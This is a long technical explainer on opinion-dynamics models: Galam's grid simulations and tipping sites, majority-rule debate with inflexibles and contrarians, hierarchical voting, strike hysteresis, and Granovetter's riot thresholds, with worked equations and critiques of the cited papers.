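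Some of the split results may not be final. On a periodic grid 30 wide, stable stripes consist of complete rows or columns, so the number of yes votes must be a multiple of 30. This is true of all the random runs that split, but not of the three results with counts of 492, 564 and 514. If tied people always switch, somebody was still switching when Galam recorded those three, so they do not meet his definition of equilibrium, in which no individual shifts. In checkerboard updating, a step that is an even number of people long can travel round a periodic grid forever. With open edges, the step runs off the side, and the open checkerboard run from seed 50 ended with 17 full rows.

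Based on these runs, Galam recommends checkerboard updating as a quick and efficient way for a network to reach unanimity. It was quick, but three of his six runs with it ended divided. He also suggests that social media companies could speed up or hinder agreement by changing the order in which users exchange views. He argues that people without coordination would all update at once and get stuck, so every community needs a framework to organise its discussions. But uncoordinated people are more likely to reconsider at different times, as in random updating, which needs no organiser and produced unanimity from three of the five balanced starts.

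Galam then repeated the test with slightly unbalanced starts, of the kind chance would produce. When 53 per cent of the population of 900 said yes at first, everyone ended up saying no, with both open and periodic edges. A minority can therefore win on a grid this small. On a 40 by 40 grid, five of eight runs ended with coexisting domains. If a third of all such runs end this way, five or more out of eight would do so by chance about one time in ten, so this result does not show that the larger grid divides more often.

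### Do echo chambers come from discussion?

Galam defines an echo chamber as a network whose members all share the same view. He writes that the usual explanation is preferential attachment, by which he means that people seek out others who already agree with them. In his simulations, the members of an existing network start with mixed opinions, influence one another and end up unanimous, on a side that nobody chose in advance. He concludes that echo chambers result from discussion rather than precede it, and that this refutes the usual account. Society becomes polarized, in the sense of the 2024 paper, because separate networks settle on different answers at random.

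The simulations show that discussion alone, without selection, can produce groups of people who hear only their own view on a fixed network with starting opinions assigned at random. With two stripes on a periodic 30 by 30 grid, 780 of the 900 people have no contact who disagrees with them, even though the population may be evenly divided.

Galam's model cannot rule out that selection contributes to agreement between neighbours, because it fixes who talks to whom before the first round. No one ever drops a contact who disagrees or looks for one who agrees. Selection and influence could both operate in the same network, and they could reinforce each other if people first fell out with some of their contacts and then converged with the rest.

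The final pattern doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, since both end with connected people who agree. To tell them apart, we would need data that follow a network over time, which Galam's paper doesn't contain. If discussion is responsible, people already in contact should start out disagreeing and then converge, whereas if selection is responsible, opinions should stay the same while contacts change.

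His account also applies only to questions on which people have no prior leaning, as he acknowledges. If members of a network already share a bias, because they have similar backgrounds or met through a common cause, the side they settle on is not random.

### Adding a few people who never switch

In the mean-field treatment, a single biased person is enough to decide which unanimous state is better. Galam (2025), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking, Group Decision Making and Beyond 2*, expected stripes and other domains to weaken this effect on a grid. He tested this by simulating 900 people with J = 1, open edges and mostly sequential updating. The biased people were inflexible, with biases of strength 5, and everyone else was unbiased.

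| Starting choices | Biased people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| half yes, half no | none | all no |
| the same | one yes, one no | no wins, but a small yes domain survives |
| the same | both moved to new places | no wins, but a small yes domain survives |
| the same | the same new places, biases exchanged | yes takes over the grid |
| all no | 81 yes (9%) | all yes |
| all no | 72 yes (8%) | no complete reversal |
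| all no | 18 yes, at chosen places | 136 say yes |
| all no | 30 yes, at chosen places | 116 say yes |
| all no | 31 yes, at chosen places | 530 say yes |
| half yes, half no | 11% yes, 10% no | yes wins one run of two |
| half yes, half no | 12% yes, 10% no | yes wins both runs |

Swapping the positions of two people, one biased towards yes and the other towards no, changed which side won, even though the starting choices were the same and neither side had an advantage. Galam then placed two people of each kind in the upper left of the grid, and four very similar arrangements again produced different winners.

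He calls the places where a bias has this effect "tipping sites". They look no different from other places on the grid, and he compares them to cracks in a material.

The sequential method makes these comparisons cleaner than the ones between orders of updating. Both runs start from the same choices and update in the same order, so only the added or exchanged biases can have caused the different result. Galam has therefore shown that a small change can redirect a population of 900. It is still unclear how often this happens and whether the particular place matters.

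Geometry explains how the yes domains survive. In an open grid, a rectangular block in a corner of the grid has only one exposed corner. The person there faces a tie, so an unbiased block would start to wear away from that corner. If that person is inflexible, the whole block is stable. One of Galam's surviving domains is in the lower right part of the grid, where a single biased person could keep it stable.

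### How many inflexible people does a reversal need?

Galam's reversals from a unanimous no resemble bootstrap percolation, a process in which a site becomes occupied once enough of its neighbours are. An unbiased person who says no can switch only if at least two of their four contacts say yes. *Hysteresis and Avalanches in the Random Field Ising Model* describes how domains under a two-neighbour rule on a square grid grow into separate rectangles until, at a critical point, one suddenly spreads over the whole grid. A small increase in the share of inflexible people can therefore make a large difference, as it does between 8 and 9 per cent. The match is not exact, because a person in Galam's simulations whose contacts are evenly split can also switch back.

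The critical percentage depends on the size of the grid. *Hysteresis in the Random Field Ising Model and Bootstrap Percolation* finds that the outside field needed to reverse a grid falls slowly as the grid grows, because a larger grid has more places where a reversal can start. A figure between 8 and 9 per cent would at best be right for 900 people. Galam also does not make clear how he placed the biases in these runs. He lists three cases, with biases on 15, 9 and 8 per cent of sites, but then writes that the places were random in the first three and selected in the last. If he selected the places for the 8 per cent run, it differs from the other two in the arrangement of the biases as well as their number.

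The two-neighbour rule also sets a minimum number of inflexible people needed for complete reversal. This follows from the total length of a fence drawn around each group of people who say yes, including along the outer edge of the grid. When someone with two yes neighbours joins them, at least two lengths of fence disappear and at most two new ones appear, so the total never increases. One isolated person needs 4 lengths and the full grid needs 120, so at least 30 inflexible people are necessary. The four people in the corners have only two contacts and can switch when one of them says yes, which lowers the minimum to 28.

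The 18 biased people in Galam's smallest case could therefore never have converted everyone, wherever he put them. Thirty can, if they stand along the diagonal of the grid and the others reconsider in random order. Their neighbours face ties at first, and yes can then spread through one row or column after another without anyone acting against the balance of pulls on them. Galam's own placement of 30 ended with 116 people saying yes, fewer than the 136 he got with 18, so the arrangement matters much more than the number. The jump from 116 to 530 when he added one more person also depends on the arrangement, so 31 is not a general threshold.

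The runs with 11 and 12 per cent are weaker evidence. Yes had 99 inflexible supporters against 90 in one and 108 against 90 in the other. Galam concludes that an extra 2 per cent ensures victory, but if each run were a coin toss, yes would still win both a quarter of the time. It would take about 200 runs to distinguish a 60 per cent chance of winning from an even chance.

### When would "tipping sites" be a general property?

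Galam's own results show that the influence of a site depends on the starting choices. He put one person biased towards yes at the same place in four balanced populations:

- In one, the result changed from unanimous no to unanimous yes.
- In another that would have ended at unanimous no, some yes domains survived as a minority.
- In a population that would have split into two equal domains, the split remained equal.
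- In another that would have split equally, yes gained a majority.

The effect was equally uneven when yes started with less than half the votes. A single biased person made almost no difference when 44 per cent said yes at first, but one population that started at 45 per cent ended with 630 people saying yes. Moving the biased person increased support for yes in that population but had no effect in another that also started at 45 per cent.

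Influence also depends on the order of updating. In one population with random updating, six biased people at chosen places turned a large majority for no into a large majority for yes, and five were not enough. With sequential updating, the same six from the same start did not produce a majority for yes. Galam presents these runs as evidence that tipping sites are not an artefact of sequential updating. The runs show that such sites can be found under both methods, but that a site which matters under one may not matter under the other.

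The published version, *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking, Group Decision Making and Beyond 2* (2025), adds larger grids, up to 100 by 100. Galam enlarged a 30 by 30 grid in steps, keeping its original choices and two people biased towards yes. At widths of 30, 50 and 60, these two people changed the outcome from a unanimous no to a unanimous yes. At 70, the outcome without them was no longer a unanimous no, but with them it was still a unanimous yes. At 100, the population chose yes without them. Two people among 3,600 can therefore decide the outcome in some circumstances, though all these runs extend a single starting pattern.

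Galam acknowledges that he found the sites by trial and error and that they change with the starting choices. He also writes that the probability of a site being a tipping site is "of measure zero", which is hard to reconcile with how easily he found them. He thinks a systematic search would need more computing power than he has. But testing each of 900 sites, with a bias in each direction, on 1,000 starting patterns would take 1.8 million runs on a small grid, fewer than the 6.4 million that Godrèche and Pleimling ran.

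Researchers making such a search would first have to report how many sites have an effect and how many do not. A few successes found by trial are not enough to tell whether one site in three is decisive or one in three hundred. Researchers would also have to compare a lasting bias with a smaller change, such as one ordinary person starting with yes instead of no, because the bias may reverse the result only because any small disturbance can. If changing a single starting choice reversed the result just as often, the whole population would be sensitive, not just a few weak points.

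The same sites would then have to remain influential over many starting patterns and many orders of updating. On an unbiased periodic grid, no site can matter more than another over all random starts, because every position has the same surroundings. On an open grid, sites near the edge could differ from those in the middle. Social networks vary more, because some people have many contacts and others few. Romero used 30 networks for each setting and found that the best-connected voters were the last to return to their own party as biases grew stronger. A comparable study of influence could test whether well-connected people, or those who link separate groups, are more often decisive.

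Galam warns that someone could steer opinion on social media with little effort by placing a few biases well. A manipulator would need to know everyone's current opinion and the order in which they will reconsider to use a tipping site that exists only for one starting pattern and one order of updating. A site that stayed influential when both changed would be a much more practical target, but Galam's simulations have not yet identified one.

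## How is the model related to Galam's majority-rule model?

On a grid everyone keeps the same four contacts, which is why stripes and corner blocks can last for ever. Galam's better-known model of opinion has no fixed network. In each round it shuffles the whole population into new small discussion groups, and everyone in a group adopts the answer most of its members held. *Unanimity, Coexistence, and Rigidity* (2023) compares these groups to the conversations people have over dinner, at lunch or on the way to work.

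The two models are easy to confuse because they share an author, a choice between two answers and a tendency towards unanimity. *Reality Inspired Voter Models* (2018), a review, distinguishes the zero-temperature Ising update, in which one person adopts the majority view of their neighbours, from a form of majority rule in which a whole group adopts its own majority view at once.

A straight boundary between yes and no on a grid can move under majority rule, but not in the random-field model. Suppose that a yes person on the boundary meets with all four of their neighbours. The group has four yes votes and one no vote, so the no person across the boundary switches to yes. With J = 1, this lowers the score U by 4. Majority rule therefore does not always raise U, and it does not maximise any other score. Krapivsky and Redner, in *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems*,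 found in 2003 that stripes are unstable because their boundaries can move in this way. Their grids always reached unanimity, though very slowly once stripes had formed.

### A debate in groups of three

Let p be the share of the population that says yes. A group of three drawn at random has three yes votes with probability p³ and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p). In both cases the whole group ends at yes, so the share after one round is

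p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

The change in one round is p′ − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is negative below one half and positive above it. The threshold is therefore 1/2, and the side that starts ahead wins. Close to the threshold, each round multiplies the lead by about 1.5.

A side that starts with 43 per cent falls to 39.6 per cent after one round, then to 34.6, 27.6, 18.7, 9.1, 2.4 and 0.2. (Galam's 2008 review prints 20, 10 and 3 per cent for the fourth, fifth and sixth rounds, which is slightly too high.)

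When everyone talks to everyone, the random-field model gives the same winner as the debate model, but each person responds to the full count. In the debate model, each person hears only two others per round. Many hear a misleading sample, as the people with four random contacts did earlier, but they meet new people in the next round and the errors shrink.

For a single person, Galam's rule and the random-field rule can coincide. Under Galam's rule, someone who counts their own vote in a group of three switches only if both of the others disagree. An unbiased person with two contacts in the random-field model does the same if they keep their opinion at a tie. *Contrarian Majority Dynamics* (Galam, 2026) treats counting one's own vote as a basic difference from physics, because a spin responds only to its neighbours. For people who follow the majority, however, their own vote in a group of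 three only settles ties. The larger difference is that contacts change every round in Galam's model.

Galam also objects to the common description of the equation as a mean-field approximation. He argues that shuffling is part of the model, so the make-up of the groups follows exactly from p and the equation neglects nothing. This is right for an infinite population, but in a finite one the number of yes votes in one group affects how many are left for the others, and chance can reverse the result.

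### Electing representatives with the same formula

Galam first used the formula to model hierarchical voting, in which nobody changes their mind. Each group of three elects a representative who holds the group's majority view. The representatives form new groups of three and elect the next level, until one group elects a president. Here p is the probability that a representative at a given level favours yes.

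Galam illustrates the contrast with nine people in three groups, which contain two, one and three yes votes. In one round of debate, two people change their answers, one in each direction. In the hierarchy, the groups elect two yes representatives and one no representative, who then elect a yes president, but the nine voters keep their original opinions.

Adding a level to the hierarchy triples the number of voters needed, while another round of debate takes more time but no more voters. A side with 40 per cent support has about a 20 per cent chance of winning the presidency in a three-level hierarchy with 27 voters at the bottom. With six levels and 729 voters, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent.

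The calculation assumes that voters are assigned to groups at random. With seven levels, a side that could choose who went in each group would need only two votes in every group it had to win, or 2⁷ = 128 of the 2,187 voters (6 per cent).

Galam's model also assumes that each voter favours yes independently with probability p, so the number of supporters varies. Lanchier and Taylor (2013), in *Galam's bottom-up hierarchical system and public debate model revisited*, fixed the number of supporters and placed them at random. With nine voters and two levels, if exactly four voters favour yes, yes wins in 27 of the 126 possible placements, or 21 per cent. If each voter instead favours yes with probability 4/9, yes wins 38 per cent of the time, because there are sometimes more than four supporters. Lanchier and Taylor found that the shift from near-certain defeat to near-certain victory is sharper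 with a fixed number of supporters, especially in small populations.

### When ties go to the status quo

Groups of four can divide two against two. Galam assumes that a change of policy requires a clear majority, so a tied group keeps the status quo and all four members say no. Yes then needs at least three votes:

p′ = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) = 4p³ − 3p⁴

Setting p′ equal to p gives the two unanimous solutions, p = 0 and p = 1. Dividing them out leaves 3p² − p − 1 = 0, whose positive root is the threshold:

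p = (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77

Support for a reform that starts at 69 per cent falls to 63 per cent, then 53, 37, 14 and 1. In a simulated hierarchy of 16,384 voters, Galam and Wonczak found that 77.05 per cent support won the presidency but 76.07 per cent did not. Galam suggests that opposition inside the communist parties of eastern Europe may have grown unseen for decades until it passed such a threshold. He assumes the threshold for the sake of argument and does not measure the opposition.

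In *Phase Transition in Democratic Opinion Dynamics*, Gärtner and Zehmakan (2019) proved that such a threshold exists when all groups are the same size, three or more, and when sizes between three and 16 are mixed. For even sizes, the threshold falls as groups grow, from 0.77 for groups of four to about 0.65 for groups of six, because ties become rarer. Pairs have no threshold, because any disagreement in a pair is a tie, so even one defender of the status quo is enough to convert everybody in the end. Small groups therefore protect the status quo most. *Unanimity, Coexistence, and Rigidity* gives an example with a threshold of 0.85, in which 30 per cent of people meet in pairs, 20 per cent stay alone and the rest meet in threes, fours and fives.

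A tie need not always go the same way. If k is the probability that a tied group of four chooses yes, the equation becomes

p′ = 4p³ − 3p⁴ + 6kp²(1 − p)²

Galam interprets k as a shared prejudice that guides people once arguments have left them in doubt. When k = 1, yes needs only 23 per cent support to take over. When k = 1/2, the equation reduces to the one for groups of three, and it does so too if tied groups simply keep their two-two split. (The 2023 paper's formula for the threshold has the roles of k = 0 and k = 1 reversed, although its discussion of minority victories is correct.)

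An outside pressure in the random-field model can act like Galam's tie rule. If each person has four contacts, drawn afresh each round, and the pressure towards no is weaker than 2J, it affects only people whose contacts are evenly split. The share of yes then follows the same equation as under the tie rule, and even an arbitrarily weak pressure raises the support that a reform needs from 50 to 77 per cent. If everyone talked to everyone, the same pressure would matter only when the vote was almost level.

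The resemblance ends in a lasting committee of four. In a two-two split, each member feels a net pull of J towards the other side. A pressure weaker than J cannot cancel that pull, so the first member to reconsider decides the result.

### How many inflexible people guarantee victory?

Suppose that a share a of the population always says yes. These inflexible people vote in their groups but ignore the result. They change the outcome only when one of them meets two people who say no, because an ordinary yes voter would then switch. This adds a(1 − p)² to the share of yes:

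p′ = 3p² − 2p³ + a(1 − p)²

Apart from p = 1, the shares that do not change from one round to the next are the solutions of 2p² − (1 + a)p + a = 0:

p = [1 + a ± √(1 − 6a + a²)]/4

The larger solution is the threshold and the smaller one is a stable minority. If 10 per cent of people are inflexible, yes wins from any start above 43.5 per cent, and from a lower start it settles at 11.5 per cent instead of disappearing. As a rises, the two solutions approach each other. They meet when 1 − 6a + a² = 0, at

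a = 3 − 2√2 ≈ 0.17

Above this share, yes wins whatever its initial support. Galam and Jacobs (2007) derived this result in *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics* and found that victory can be slow. If 20 per cent of people are inflexible yes supporters and nobody else supports yes at first, yes needs 15 rounds to reach a majority and 21 to convert everyone. Galam and Jacobs point out that a round may represent days of real discussion, so a campaign could end long before the model reaches its final state.

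If a share b of people is inflexible for no, the equation gains the term −bp². When both sides have equal shares of inflexible people, the initial majority still wins as long as each share is below 25 per cent, though it can no longer convert everyone. Above 25 per cent each, the population always ends evenly split. A small difference between the shares can let an initial minority win. With 17 per cent inflexible for yes and 15 per cent for no, yes wins from a starting share of 48 per cent, although it takes eight rounds to move ahead.

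Inflexible people correspond exactly to people in the random-field model whose bias exceeds 2J, which is enough to hold out against two contacts. Galam (2026), in *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics*, equates inflexibles with the biased people of his 1997 model. But that model's main results concern biases that can be overcome, which the majority rule for groups of three does not include.

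The 17 per cent figure also depends on whether people count their own vote. If they left it out and followed the majority of three others, the figure would be 1/9, or 11 per cent, because an undecided person would no longer add weight to the answer they already held. On a fixed grid, where inflexible people are placed matters too.

### Contrarians

Galam, in *Contrarian Deterministic Effect*, introduced another kind of person in 2004, to explain elections that end almost level. A contrarian votes in the group like everyone else and then adopts the opposite of the group's majority. If each person acts as a contrarian with probability x, the share of yes after one round is

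p′ = (1 − 2x)(3p² − 2p³) + x

Near an even split, majority rule multiplies a lead by 3/2, and a share x of contrarians multiplies it by 1 − 2x. The lead grows only if the product exceeds 1, so the critical share is 1/6. With 10 per cent contrarians, the initial majority settles at about 85 per cent, while with 20 per cent the population ends evenly split whatever its starting point.

Equal numbers of inflexible people on the two sides can also produce an even split, but the two kinds of split differ in how many people keep changing their answers. With 20 per cent contrarians and groups of three, 35 per cent of the population changes answer in every round and the changes cancel. With a quarter of the population inflexible on each side, only 12.5 per cent changes. *Unanimity, Coexistence, and Rigidity* calls the division produced by contrarians fluid and the one produced by inflexible people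 frozen, and suggests that the frozen kind is more likely to breed hatred. That suggestion is a conjecture, because the equations do not include hatred.

*Two-opinions-dynamics generated by inflexibles and non-contrarian and contrarian floaters* (Jacobs and Galam, 2019) combines inflexibles and contrarians in one equation. If a share b of the population is inflexible on each side and a fraction x of everyone else is contrarian, an even split is stable in this equation when (1 − 2x)(3/2 − 2b) is below 1. With 10 per cent inflexible on each side, an even split becomes stable once contrarians exceed 11.5 per cent of the others, compared with 16.7 per cent when nobody is inflexible.

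Contrarians have no exact counterpart in the random-field model. A permanent contrarian would respond to other people with a negative J, while they would respond to the contrarian with a positive one. They would therefore have no common score, as in the game of matching pennies.

In *Contrarian Majority Dynamics*, Galam argues that contrarians should not be treated as noise, even though the equation above would be the same if everyone made mistakes with probability x. He uses a test from probability theory. If an energy function governs a process, the chance of going round any loop of states must be the same in both directions. He applied the test to a group of three that votes repeatedly. When all three members update at once, one of the loops fails the test because the chances in the two directions differ by a factor of (x/(1 − x))², which is 1/81 for 10 per cent contrarians.

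When one member updates at a time, every loop passes, so an energy function does exist. It is a familiar one. In the long run the group visits each list of answers as often as an unbiased committee of three would under the logit rule at

T = 2J / ln[(1 − x)/x]

or about 0.91J for 10 per cent contrarians. Galam still concludes that contrarians differ from heat under both schemes, because the probabilities of groups drawn from a well-mixed population do not fit the energy function. But a noisy magnet of three spins would fail in the same way if someone kept exchanging its spins with those of other magnets. His case is convincing for simultaneous updating. For updating one at a time, the mismatch comes from the shuffling and not from the contrarians.

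### Prejudice, unanimity and group reversal

In a recent ratio-dependent version of the model, Galam gives contrarians one probability of opposing the majority in a unanimous group and another in a group divided two to one. An even split of opinion in the population becomes stable when the two probabilities add up to more than 1/3. Contrarians who oppose only unanimous groups must therefore do so with a probability above 1/3 to stabilize the even split, compared with 1/6 for contrarians who are equally likely to act in either kind of group.

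In *Interaction size and dissent tolerance in majority-rule dynamics with collective reversal*, Muslim, Anugraha NQZ and colleagues (2026) model groups that can reverse their opinion collectively. A group that is unanimous, or has no more than a set number of dissenters, adopts the opposite of its majority with some probability. Above a critical probability, these reversals make an even split stable. If only unanimous groups can reverse, the critical probability is 1/3 for groups of three, as for Galam's individual contrarians, and 1/2 for groups of four. For groups of five or more it would have to exceed 1, so reversal can never stabilise an even split. This is because unanimous groups are too rare. In an evenly divided population, only one in 16 groups of five is unanimous.

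Allowing one dissenter lowers the critical probability for groups of five to 0.35. Larger groups require more tolerance. Muslim and colleagues' approximation implies that, in groups of 100, reversal must be possible with more than 40 dissenters. They suggest that reversal could represent an organised counter-narrative, and say that nobody can measure the tolerance directly as a psychological quantity.

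Contrarians alone push a population towards an even split, but when a prejudice in favour of the status quo decides ties, they can help defeat a reform that almost everyone supports at first. Galam (2024), in *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics*, found that combining contrarians with such a tie rule usually leaves only one possible outcome, whatever the initial support. In groups of four whose ties all go to no, a reform with 95 per cent support wins easily without contrarians. With 10 per cent contrarians, its support declines round after round and ends at about 10 per cent. The contrarians keep bringing no voters back into a population that agrees on yes, and the tie rule then increases their number. About 5.5 per cent contrarians are enough to make the reform's defeat certain.

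Galam concludes that open debate seldom preserves the initial majority. This follows if all combinations of k and x are equally plausible, because it holds for most of them. Whether it holds for real debates depends on their values of k and x, which the model doesn't specify.

### How long a debate takes

Krapivsky and Redner studied how long a population takes to reach unanimity when one random group of three meets at a time. In one unit of time, each person takes part in one discussion on average. If opinion is unevenly divided at the start, the time to unanimity grows as ln N, the natural logarithm of the population. If it is evenly split, the time grows as 2 ln N, because chance must first create a lead. For a million people, these leading terms give about 14 units with a clear initial majority and about 28 with an even split.

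Galam's version is faster because all the groups meet at once, a difference that *Majority Rule Dynamics in Finite Dimensions* also notes. Gärtner and Zehmakan proved that the number of rounds grows only as log log N when groups have three or more members. Near unanimity, a dissenter in a group of three survives only by meeting another dissenter, so a dissenting share of p becomes about 3p² in the next round. A side that starts at 43 per cent disappears in about nine rounds in a population of a million, and in nine or ten in a population of a billion. When groups meet one at a time, the last few dissenters remain until they happen to be picked, which is why the time to consensus grows as ln N.

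When groups are pairs and ties go to the status quo, the number of rounds needed to reach consensus grows as log N, because the status quo may start with only one supporter and the number of supporters can at most double each round.

### Who wins in a finite population?

With one group of three meeting at a time, it is possible to calculate the chance of an upset exactly. Krapivsky and Redner found the formula in 2003 and Lanchier and Taylor found it again ten years later. If m of the N people say yes at the start, with m between 2 and N − 2, the probability that yes wins is

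2^−(N−3) × Σ (N−3 choose z), summed from z = 0 to m − 2

This is also the probability of getting at most m − 2 heads in N − 3 tosses of a fair coin. Lanchier and Taylor write that they do not know why the answer takes such a simple form.

| People | Yes at the start | Chance that yes wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 23% |
| 20 | 9 | 31% |
| 100 | 45 | about 15% |
| 1,000 | 450 | less than 0.1% |

In *Contrarian Majority Dynamics*, Galam writes that a side starting below one half loses with probability 1, but this holds only in the limit of an infinite population. The sharp threshold of 1/2 therefore describes a large group, such as a town, better than a small one, such as a committee.

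For groups of four in which a tie counts as a no, Lanchier and Taylor proved that the threshold of 0.77 still holds when the initial number of supporters is fixed. At any given distance from the threshold, the chance that the outcome contradicts it shrinks exponentially as the population grows.

They also replaced majority rule with a proportional rule, under which a group adopts yes with a probability equal to the share of its members who say yes. The chance that yes wins is then m/N for groups of any size. The larger side's advantage therefore comes from letting the majority of each group decide, not merely from meeting in small groups.

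### Two classes that seldom listen to each other

All these results depend on thorough mixing. *Divergence and Consensus in Majority Rule* (Krapivsky and Redner, 2021) weakens the mixing by dividing the population into two equal classes. A group of three from a single class adopts its majority opinion as usual. A group with members from both classes does so only with probability ε, and otherwise nobody changes opinion.

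If ε is above 1/9, the population reaches unanimity in a time that grows as ln N. Below 1/9, it can become trapped with most of one class saying yes and most of the other saying no, although neither class prefers either answer. The time to escape grows exponentially with N. At ε = 0.03, increasing N from 40 to 120 raised the average time to unanimity from about 1,300 units to about 2.5 million.

That average combines two very different outcomes. When both classes started evenly divided, some populations of the larger size agreed after about 33 units, while others became trapped and took around nine million. Close to the critical value, the trap is hard to enter from an even start. At ε = 0.1, exponential growth appeared only when N exceeded about 4,000.

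The trapped population resembles the two departments described earlier, which could never escape their split at zero temperature. Under majority rule, the random choice of who meets whom acts as a kind of noise, so escape is certain in principle, but it may take impractically long with more than a hundred or so people. Larger discussion groups make the trap harder to maintain. For groups of five, Krapivsky and Redner put the critical ε at about 0.03 instead of 0.11.

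## What happens when the population is open to outside pressure or to newcomers?

Krapivsky and Redner's two classes could stay divided for millions of time units because their population was closed, with fixed members and no outside pressure. A population can be open in two ways. An employer, a government or a campaign's spending may push everyone towards one answer, which changes H but not the membership. Or some people may leave and others take their places, which changes the biases hᵢ even if H stays at zero.

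Even weak pressure determines which option an undecided group chooses. But pressure often changes after the group has settled on an answer, and the effect of the change then depends on that answer.

### Why a strike is easier to prevent than to end

Galam, Gefen and Shapir built their 1982 model of a plant around this case. Each worker's production runs from −1 (on strike) to +1 (working fully), and J is larger if workers spend their breaks and holidays together. H is an "effective salary" that includes pension and holiday rights, but they give no way to measure it. In his 2008 review, Galam defined it as the actual wage minus the minimum that workers expect. H can therefore turn negative if the wage falls or expectations rise.

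Let K be the total pull of a unanimous group on one person, which is nJ in the mean-field treatment. Suppose all workers expect at least 20 an hour, K is worth 3 an hour, and the temperature is zero. If everyone is working, the net pressure on each worker to work is H + K, so nobody stops until the wage falls below 17. If everyone is on strike, the net pressure is H − K, so nobody returns until the wage rises above 23.

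| Wage | Best state | If everyone is working | If everyone is on strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | work | they keep working | they return to work |
| 21 | work | they keep working | they stay on strike |
| 19 | strike | they keep working | they stay on strike |
| 16 | strike | they walk out | they stay on strike |

At wages between 17 and 23, whether the plant is working depends on past conditions as well as the present wage, which physicists call hysteresis. An employer who cuts the wage from 21 to 18 sees no effect at first, and could make work the best state again by paying a little over 20. Once a strike has begun, the employer has to pay more than 23 to end it.

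At a wage of 18, the working plant is in a metastable state, meaning that it is stable against any single person's switch but is not the best state. If a small group walks out, everyone else can follow. The share of the workforce that must stop before the others follow is more than a third at a wage of 19, a sixth at 18 and one in twenty at 17.30. Above 20 it is more than half, which agrees with Galam's remark that a minority's action has no effect while H is positive.

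Noise narrows the range in which history matters. At T = K/4, the strike starts when the wage falls to about 19.20, with 15 per cent of workers already off the job, and work resumes at about 20.80. At T = K/2 or above, production follows the wage smoothly in both directions. The 1982 paper calls this the "individual phase", as opposed to the "collective phase" at lower noise. (Its list of conclusions states that a higher ratio of T to J raises production in a working plant. The analysis earlier in the paper correctly gives the opposite.)

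The strike example illustrates hysteresis well but is weak evidence about real strikes. In the model, strikers lose no pay, no union bargains, and a strike is exactly as intense as the work before it. Galam, Gefen and Shapir acknowledged that other models might treat work and strikes differently. Galam wrote in 2008 that nobody had yet drawn a precise prediction from the model.

### Smooth change or a sudden jump

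Real workers do not all expect the same minimum, and the 1982 paper proposed varying it in later work. In the random-field model, these differences are the biases hᵢ. At zero temperature in a large population, person i says yes if

hᵢ + Km + H > 0

where m is the average choice, C/N. The people who say no are those whose bias is below −Km − H. If F(x) is the share of the population with a bias below x, then a share F(−Km − H) says no and the rest say yes. Subtracting the first share from the second gives

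m = 1 − 2F(−Km − H)

In 1993, Sethna, Dahmen and colleagues, in *Hysteresis and hierarchies*, used this equation to study magnets in a slowly changing field.

Now raise the pressure slightly. It converts people who were just short of saying yes, their new choices raise m, and the higher m converts others. If f is the density of biases at the margin −Km − H, the total response is

dm/dH = 2f/(1 − 2Kf)

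Without imitation the response would be 2f, so imitation multiplies it by 1/(1 − 2Kf). The multiplier becomes infinite when 2Kf reaches 1. For normally distributed biases centred on zero, with standard deviation s, the density is highest at the centre, where it equals 1/(s√(2π)). Opinion therefore changes smoothly as long as K is below

s√(π/2) ≈ 1.25s

and jumps if K is above it. Bouchaud prints this constant as √(2π), about 2.5, but his own condition for the critical point gives half that value. Guioth and Jack's result for bell-curve biases also agrees with 1.25, because the majority in their equation disappears when the standard deviation reaches 1.6γ, or 0.8K.

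| K | Response at the centre, compared with no imitation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5s | 1.7 times |
| s | 4.9 times |
| 1.2s | 24 times |
| above 1.25s | a jump |

The jump can be large. If the plant workers' minimum wages follow a bell curve around 20 with a standard deviation of 1.50, then K = 2s. As the wage falls, the most demanding workers stop first, and at about 19.45 some 83 per cent are still working. Even a tiny further cut leaves only 1 per cent at work. When the wage rises again, the share at work stays low until about 20.55, then jumps from 17 to 99 per cent. Differences between workers have narrowed the range of hysteresis from 6 an hour to 1.10. With a standard deviation above 2.40, there would be no jump and no hysteresis.

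Bouchaud applies this to a company that sells one product at a single price. If customers imitate one another strongly, high and low demand can both be stable at the same price. Nadal and colleagues found that the most profitable price is generally just below the one at which the high-demand state disappears. A small change in customers' tastes can then lower that limit below the posted price, causing sales to collapse.

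The figure of 1.25 belongs to the mean-field treatment. When people respond only to particular contacts, a jump needs stronger imitation or a more uniform population. Multiplying the critical couplings that Bouchaud lists by the number of contacts gives:

| Arrangement | Contacts | K needed for a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone responds to the average | all | 1.25s |
| Cubic grid | 6 | about 2.8s |
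| Square grid | 4 | about 6.2s |
| Line, or branching tree with three contacts each | 2 or 3 | no jump at any K |

Hysteresis can also occur without a jump. In the mean-field equation, opinion retraces its path exactly if K is below the critical value, but Sethna and colleagues call this an artefact. They simulated a cubic grid of 27,000 sites with biases so varied that no jump occurred, and still found clear hysteresis. Where people respond to their own contacts, removing a pressure may therefore not undo its effect, even if opinion changed gradually as the pressure increased.

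### Granovetter's rioters

The sociologist Mark Granovetter reached the same equation without using a model of magnets, by adapting an idea from Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the proportion of the group they would have to see join a riot before joining themselves. If r is the share that has joined so far, the share in the next step is the proportion of people whose threshold is at most r. The riot stops growing when these two shares are equal.

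To translate the random-field model into these terms, write the average choice as m = 2r − 1, where r is the share that says yes. Person i then says yes once r exceeds

1/2 − (hᵢ + H)/(2K)

which is that person's threshold. An unbiased person under no pressure has a threshold of one half. A person with a bias of K has a threshold of zero and will start alone, while someone with a bias below −K will not join even if everyone else has. Outside pressure lowers all the thresholds by H/(2K). In the plant with K = 3, a pay rise of 0.60 lowers every worker's threshold for returning to work by ten percentage points. Granovetter also lists strikes among his applications, and expects teachers without tenure to need more company than those with it before they walk out.

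Granovetter's best-known example has 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person riots alone. He imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the crowds are almost identical. He concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

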